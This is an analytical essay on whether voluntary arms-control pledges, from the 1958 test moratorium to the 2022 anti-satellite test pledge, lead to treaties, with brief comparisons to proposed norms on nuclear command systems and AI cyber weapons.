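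The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October, according to NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*. Article IV of the treaty made the promise legally binding in almost the same words. All the nuclear-armed states have joined, but the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) notes that the treaty does not clearly prohibit conventional weapons in orbit.

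Another gap in the treaty's wording permitted a missile that the Soviet Union tested in the 1960s, apparently the only orbital weapon its armed forces wanted. The missile entered a low orbit and braked before completing a full circle, so that it could approach the United States from the south, where there were few radars. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, revealed the system in November 1967 and said it did not violate the treaty, because it did not complete an orbit and the tests had carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union kept the missile in service from 1969 to 1983.

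The ban has faced a harder test since February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this. That December the General Assembly reaffirmed the ban by 167 votes to 4, with Russia voting against and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. In 2026, CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cited German media reports that NATO intelligence agencies expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of the year. NATO officials had not confirmed this.

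Tracking stations can follow such a satellite but cannot identify what is inside it. Military Times' *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026) describes war games in which former American officials found that existing sensors were too weak to confirm a suspected nuclear payload. The confidence of 1963 was justified only for detecting a satellite's presence.

### The test moratorium that collapsed

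In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same. The two Western governments finished the tests they had planned and agreed to stop for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, then stopped. President Eisenhower said these tests had released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue its suspension.

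The three governments had signed no agreement, and their promises soon weakened. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb two months later. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Starting on 1 September, it carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. Soviet scientists must have spent months preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but was not ready to start a large atmospheric series until the following April.

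The American government had also carried out experiments that came close to the limits of the moratorium. In 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory conducted about 35 experiments that each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than half a kilogram of TNT. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. The Soviet Union might have disagreed with that view, but it could not have detected the experiments.

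The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union keener to agree on a nuclear test ban. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

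The treaty was therefore narrower than the moratorium it followed, but the three governments could check compliance because fallout from open-air tests travels across borders, where other countries can detect it. All three complied, and the two superpowers exploded hundreds more weapons underground.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking other countries to do anything in return. He ordered the armed forces to destroy their stocks and limited research to defence. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

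Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons the year before Nixon's announcement, but the talks had made little progress. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after the announcement. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted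 to it in 1992.

The Soviet programme violated the treaty. The United States is not known to have broken Nixon's pledge, but the pledge also failed to reassure the Soviet Union. Former members of the Soviet programme say that many of them assumed the Americans were lying and had hidden a programme of their own. Destroying the American stocks was a sacrifice, but nobody could prove that every stock was gone.

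Governments have never added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. They negotiated a draft system in the 1990s, which the United States rejected in 2001. In December 2024 the General Assembly was still asking for views on whether an international agency for biological security would be feasible.

### A binding ban on using gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but not their possession. That makes it a useful example, although it was a treaty from the start and so cannot show how a voluntary pledge becomes law. Many parties joined on condition that they could reply in kind, so for them it was a promise not to use such weapons first.

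The major powers in Europe did not use gas against one another's armies in the Second World War, when each could have retaliated. Weaker opponents had less protection. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Iraq, also a party, used gas against Iran in the 1980s and suffered few consequences. This pattern suggests fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint, although governments did regard gas as different from other weapons.

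The bans on using and possessing chemical weapons have reduced the danger without ending it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession and has inspectors, opened for signature in January 1993, 68 years after the Geneva Protocol banned use. In 2023 the convention's members finished destroying their declared stocks. But according to the United Nations' summary of a 2024 resolution on the convention, the General Assembly condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. It also reported that Syria's declaration of its weapons was still not accurate and complete.

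### The promise to leave verification satellites alone

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union would not admit American inspectors to its missile bases, so the United States planned to check any agreement with satellites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, used the phrase "national technical means", which Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, describes as a polite way of saying spy satellites. Each party promised "not to interfere" with the other's means of verifying the treaty, and not to deliberately hide things from them.

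Krepon finds the same or a similar promise in nine other agreements, from the companion agreement of 1972 to New START in 2010. The repetition mattered because the treaties kept ending. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the promise remained in other agreements.

Neither superpower is publicly confirmed to have damaged the other's monitoring satellites while the promise was in force. In late 1975, bright infrared light from the Soviet Union affected American early-warning satellites. News reports suggested a laser was the cause, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from fires along gas pipelines. In 2006, an American official confirmed that a Chinese laser had illuminated an American satellite, but China had made no comparable promise to the United States.

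Several conditions made the promise easier to keep. Each side needed its own satellites to check the other's missiles, so the exchange was roughly equal. A blinded satellite stops sending useful pictures, so its owner would soon notice. A government caught interfering would also have risked a treaty it valued. But the two countries never fought a war in which either had a strong reason to destroy the other's satellites.

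New START expired on 5 February 2026. CSIS's *A New Era* and the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* both note that its promise not to interfere with satellites while they were verifying the treaty expired too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts who now see interference with an early-warning satellite could suspect that an attack is under way. This fear is reasonable, but analysts might have suspected the same in 2025, because it was never certain that the promise covered a satellite whose main job was to warn of an attack.

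Neither government has replaced it. Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year, but Donald Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The offer covered the central limits on weapons, so accepting it might not have restored the satellite promise. Asked whether the two countries had agreed to observe the expired terms during new talks, the White House spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). The Shenzhen summit produced no plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times.

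Four other protections remain, all of them weaker or narrower:

- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, contains the same promise. Krepon explains that it renews itself every five years unless a party gives notice, and neither party appears to have done so. A satellite that photographs a Russian test site could therefore still be protected, but one that counts missile silos could not.
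- A 1971 agreement, which has no expiry date, requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could lead to nuclear war. It does not forbid the interference.
- General international law restricts the use of force and interference with other countries' satellites. According to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*, legal scholars agree that it prohibits jamming and hacking satellites in peacetime. In wartime a spy satellite may be a lawful target.
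- Both countries' nuclear doctrines leave open a nuclear response to some attacks on warning or command systems, which may deter an attack on the satellites that serve them.

Breaking Defense also reports a rise in jamming, though armed forces were using only non-destructive means against satellites in current conflicts. Such attacks can still be serious. Visner and Sharfman (2021), in *Development of Cybersecurity Norms for Space Systems*, inferred that a fragile norm existed because, as of summer 2021, nobody had publicly acknowledged a cyberattack on a space system. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used an American company's satellite network. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The earlier lack of acknowledged attacks was weak evidence of a norm, since no one had yet had as good a reason to attack.

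The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement, either a treaty or an informal arrangement, that would keep New START's limits and the principle of not interfering with monitoring satellites. For decades, binding limits that both governments wanted to check supported the promise not to interfere. An informal promise would be quicker but would lack that support.

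### Tactical nuclear weapons

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons meant mainly for the battlefield. On 27 September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

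Bush acted alone because he wanted to move quickly. The Soviet Union was falling apart with thousands of tactical nuclear weapons spread across it, and the two governments' latest treaty, on long-range weapons, had taken nine years to negotiate. No treaty of the period removed as many weapons from service as quickly as the withdrawals that followed. By May 1992 Russian forces had brought the tactical weapons in the other Soviet republics back to Russia. The United States destroyed about 2,000 ground-launched warheads over the following decade.

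Neither side could inspect the other's reductions, though. American officials have said since 2004 that Russia did not complete all its promised cuts, particularly in weapons for its ground forces. Outsiders cannot verify this because Russia has never published a full account of its stocks.

As of 2026, neither government has formally withdrawn the pledges, but both have moved away from them. Russia said in 2023 that it had sent tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, one of the republics from which it had removed them. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Bush had left room for this by promising only that ships would not carry such weapons "under normal circumstances".

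No treaty limiting tactical weapons followed the pledges. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes that New START did not cover them. Russia is now thought to have well over 1,000 tactical weapons and the United States around 200. CSIS lists this imbalance among the obstacles to a new agreement. The pledges may have made a treaty harder to reach, because the United States had already given up most of the weapons it could have traded for Russian cuts.

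### Nuclear tests since the 1990s

The Soviet Union declared a test moratorium in October 1991, and the US Congress imposed one a year later. France and China stopped testing in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. These moratoria came before the treaty but have also had to substitute for it. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, but it is not one of the 44.

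According to the same report, there have been over 2,000 test explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. The average has fallen by roughly 99%, from about 40 a year before 1996 to less than one every two years. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then, and none of them has signed the treaty. The moratoria do not account for the whole decline, because the end of the Cold War and better computer simulation also reduced the demand for tests.

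The moratoria are now in doubt. On 30 October 2025, Trump said the United States would resume testing to match Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret, according to Kommersant. Both countries deny it. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that the State Department suggested in February 2026 that American tests could restart. The United States had not carried out a test explosion by the autumn.

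The accusations concern explosions small enough to hide. If engineers set off a weapon in a large underground cavity, the air cushions the shock, and under ideal conditions the seismic signal can be about 70 times weaker. A one-kiloton explosion would then look like one of about 14 tons, which monitors could miss or mistake for mining. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make such tests easier to recognise. Compliance with the moratoria is easy to check for large explosions, but whether anyone has cheated with very small ones remains disputed.

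### Anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched directly from the ground. The impact created over 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. In April 2022 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind.

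The General Assembly endorsed the idea that December by 155 votes to 9, with nine abstentions. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counts this as a defeat for Russia and China, which voted against. About three dozen countries have made the promise, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. But only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with such missiles, and only the United States among them has joined. Most of the other countries that joined lacked the ability to destroy satellites this way.

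The United States gave up little by making the promise. Missile defence interceptors use much the same technology as anti-satellite missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a satellite can be the easier target because it follows a predictable path. A country can therefore prepare to attack satellites by testing its missile defences, and it can also fire a missile at an empty point in space. But a breach would be obvious because destroying a satellite leaves debris that can be tracked. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from past tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

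No country is known to have carried out such a test since the promise began, but governments have continued to develop weapons that the promise does not cover. In September 2026 the United States confirmed that it had put weapons in orbit. In October China tested an orbital weapon designed to strike its target physically. CBS News reported that the test left no dangerous debris, and China has not made the promise.

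The American promise still stands, but the government has stopped promoting it. The Lowy Institute reports that in July 2026 an American delegate told a UN working group that the United States preferred voluntary rules, yet none of the delegate's seven proposals included the promise. Congress has not made it law. In 1985 Congress barred tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them, and the following year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The ban lapsed within a few years, and no treaty followed.

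### The cases compared

| Promise | Years until a treaty | Could outsiders see a breach? | Military value given up | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | 5, for a narrower ban | Yes, except for small underground tests | High | Soviet tests in November 1958 and from September 1961 |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | 3 | They could see the object but not its contents | Low | None confirmed |
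| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | 2 | Rarely | Low for the United States | None known by the United States; the Soviet Union broke the later treaty |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 68, from a ban on use to a ban on possession | Usually | Moderate | Italy and Iraq, among others |
| No interference with verification satellites, 1972 | None, because it was part of a treaty | The owner usually could | Low in peacetime, high in war | None confirmed between the superpowers |
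| Tactical weapons, 1991–92 | No treaty after 35 years | Rarely | Moderate | The United States says Russia did not finish its cuts |
| Test moratoria, 1991 onwards | 4 to 5 until signature; not in force after 30 | Yes, except for very small tests | Moderate | Disputed American accusations against Russia and China |
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | No treaty after 4 years | Yes, everyone could | Low | None |

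The 1958 moratorium required states to give up more military value than any other pledge in the table, and it was the only one that a major power openly abandoned. Hidden violations occurred where outsiders could see least. The sample is small and the military values are judgements rather than measurements, but both results are what we would expect from the repeated game.

The non-interference norm most resembles the satellite promise, which used nearly the same words and protected systems that each side relied on to judge the other's forces. However, the satellite promise protected spying, so that each country could photograph the other's missiles. A pledge covering nuclear command networks would have to keep spies out, or at least find a way to tolerate them. Malicious code can also sit unnoticed in a network for years, whereas a government soon knows when its satellite can no longer take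 pictures. And because there is no treaty, a government that interfered with a command network would not lose one.

The norm of human control is similar to the ban on weapons in orbit, in that the governments making the promise had little wish to do what it forbids. But violations are harder to detect, because radar can find an object in orbit while a new program in a command centre leaves nothing for a rival to see. In that respect the norm is closer to the ban on biological weapons, under which the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme for nearly two decades. Governments have less reason to hide an automatic launch system than a biological weapon, since a secret biological weapon could still kill an enemy, but a secret launch system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. That would not stop a government that wanted such a system as insurance against losing its leaders.

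The proposed norm on AI cyber weapons has two versions, each with a different precedent. Banning the development of attack models would be like banning biological weapons, because the same laboratory can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the same model can repair software or attack it. The ban on models could be even harder to enforce, because a few engineers could keep a copy of a model, whereas Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might defect. A promise not to use AI against hospitals and power grids would be more like the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them. However, victims of a cyberattack often do not know who attacked them, whereas armies usually knew who had gassed them.

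The control clause, which would require states to stop AI agents that break into foreign computers, most resembles the anti-satellite pledge. Both concern harm that others can observe, and a major power would give up little by accepting either. But an AI agent can be harder to trace than a missile, which radar can track back to the country that launched it, because the agent might be running on rented computers in a third country.

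### Whether pledges lead to treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention all followed earlier pledges, but looking only at successful treaties doesn't show how often pledges lead to treaties. That requires starting from the pledges, including those that people have mostly forgotten.

The table contains six voluntary pledges, not counting the Geneva Protocol and the satellite clause. At least four more belong on the list. China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982. In 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. None of these four promises produced a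 treaty of its own. Of the ten pledges, three led to a treaty that entered into force and one led to a treaty that has not yet done so.

A success rate of three or four in ten would be encouraging if treaties were less common without pledges. Nobody knows whether they are, because nobody has a complete list of the treaties that governments proposed and dropped. Some important treaties followed no such pledge. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles without first pledging to.

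The three successful pledges came when governments were already working towards an agreement. The Geneva test-ban talks began on the same day as the testing moratorium, and Britain had proposed a biological weapons ban before Nixon's announcement. The same political interest could therefore have produced both the pledge and the treaty. The pledges probably still helped. The 1963 resolution gave the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty wording that both superpowers had already accepted, and Nixon's decision left the American armed forces with no biological arsenal to defend in the talks.

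A pledge can also make a treaty less urgent. For 30 years, the United States has benefited from other countries' restraint in nuclear testing without ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so its senators have had little reason to accept a binding ban.

The three pledges that led to treaties in force did so within five years, while the pledges on tactical weapons have not produced one in 35 years. A pledge on nuclear command systems or AI would start from a weaker position than those three did, because no government is currently negotiating a treaty on either subject with its main rivals.
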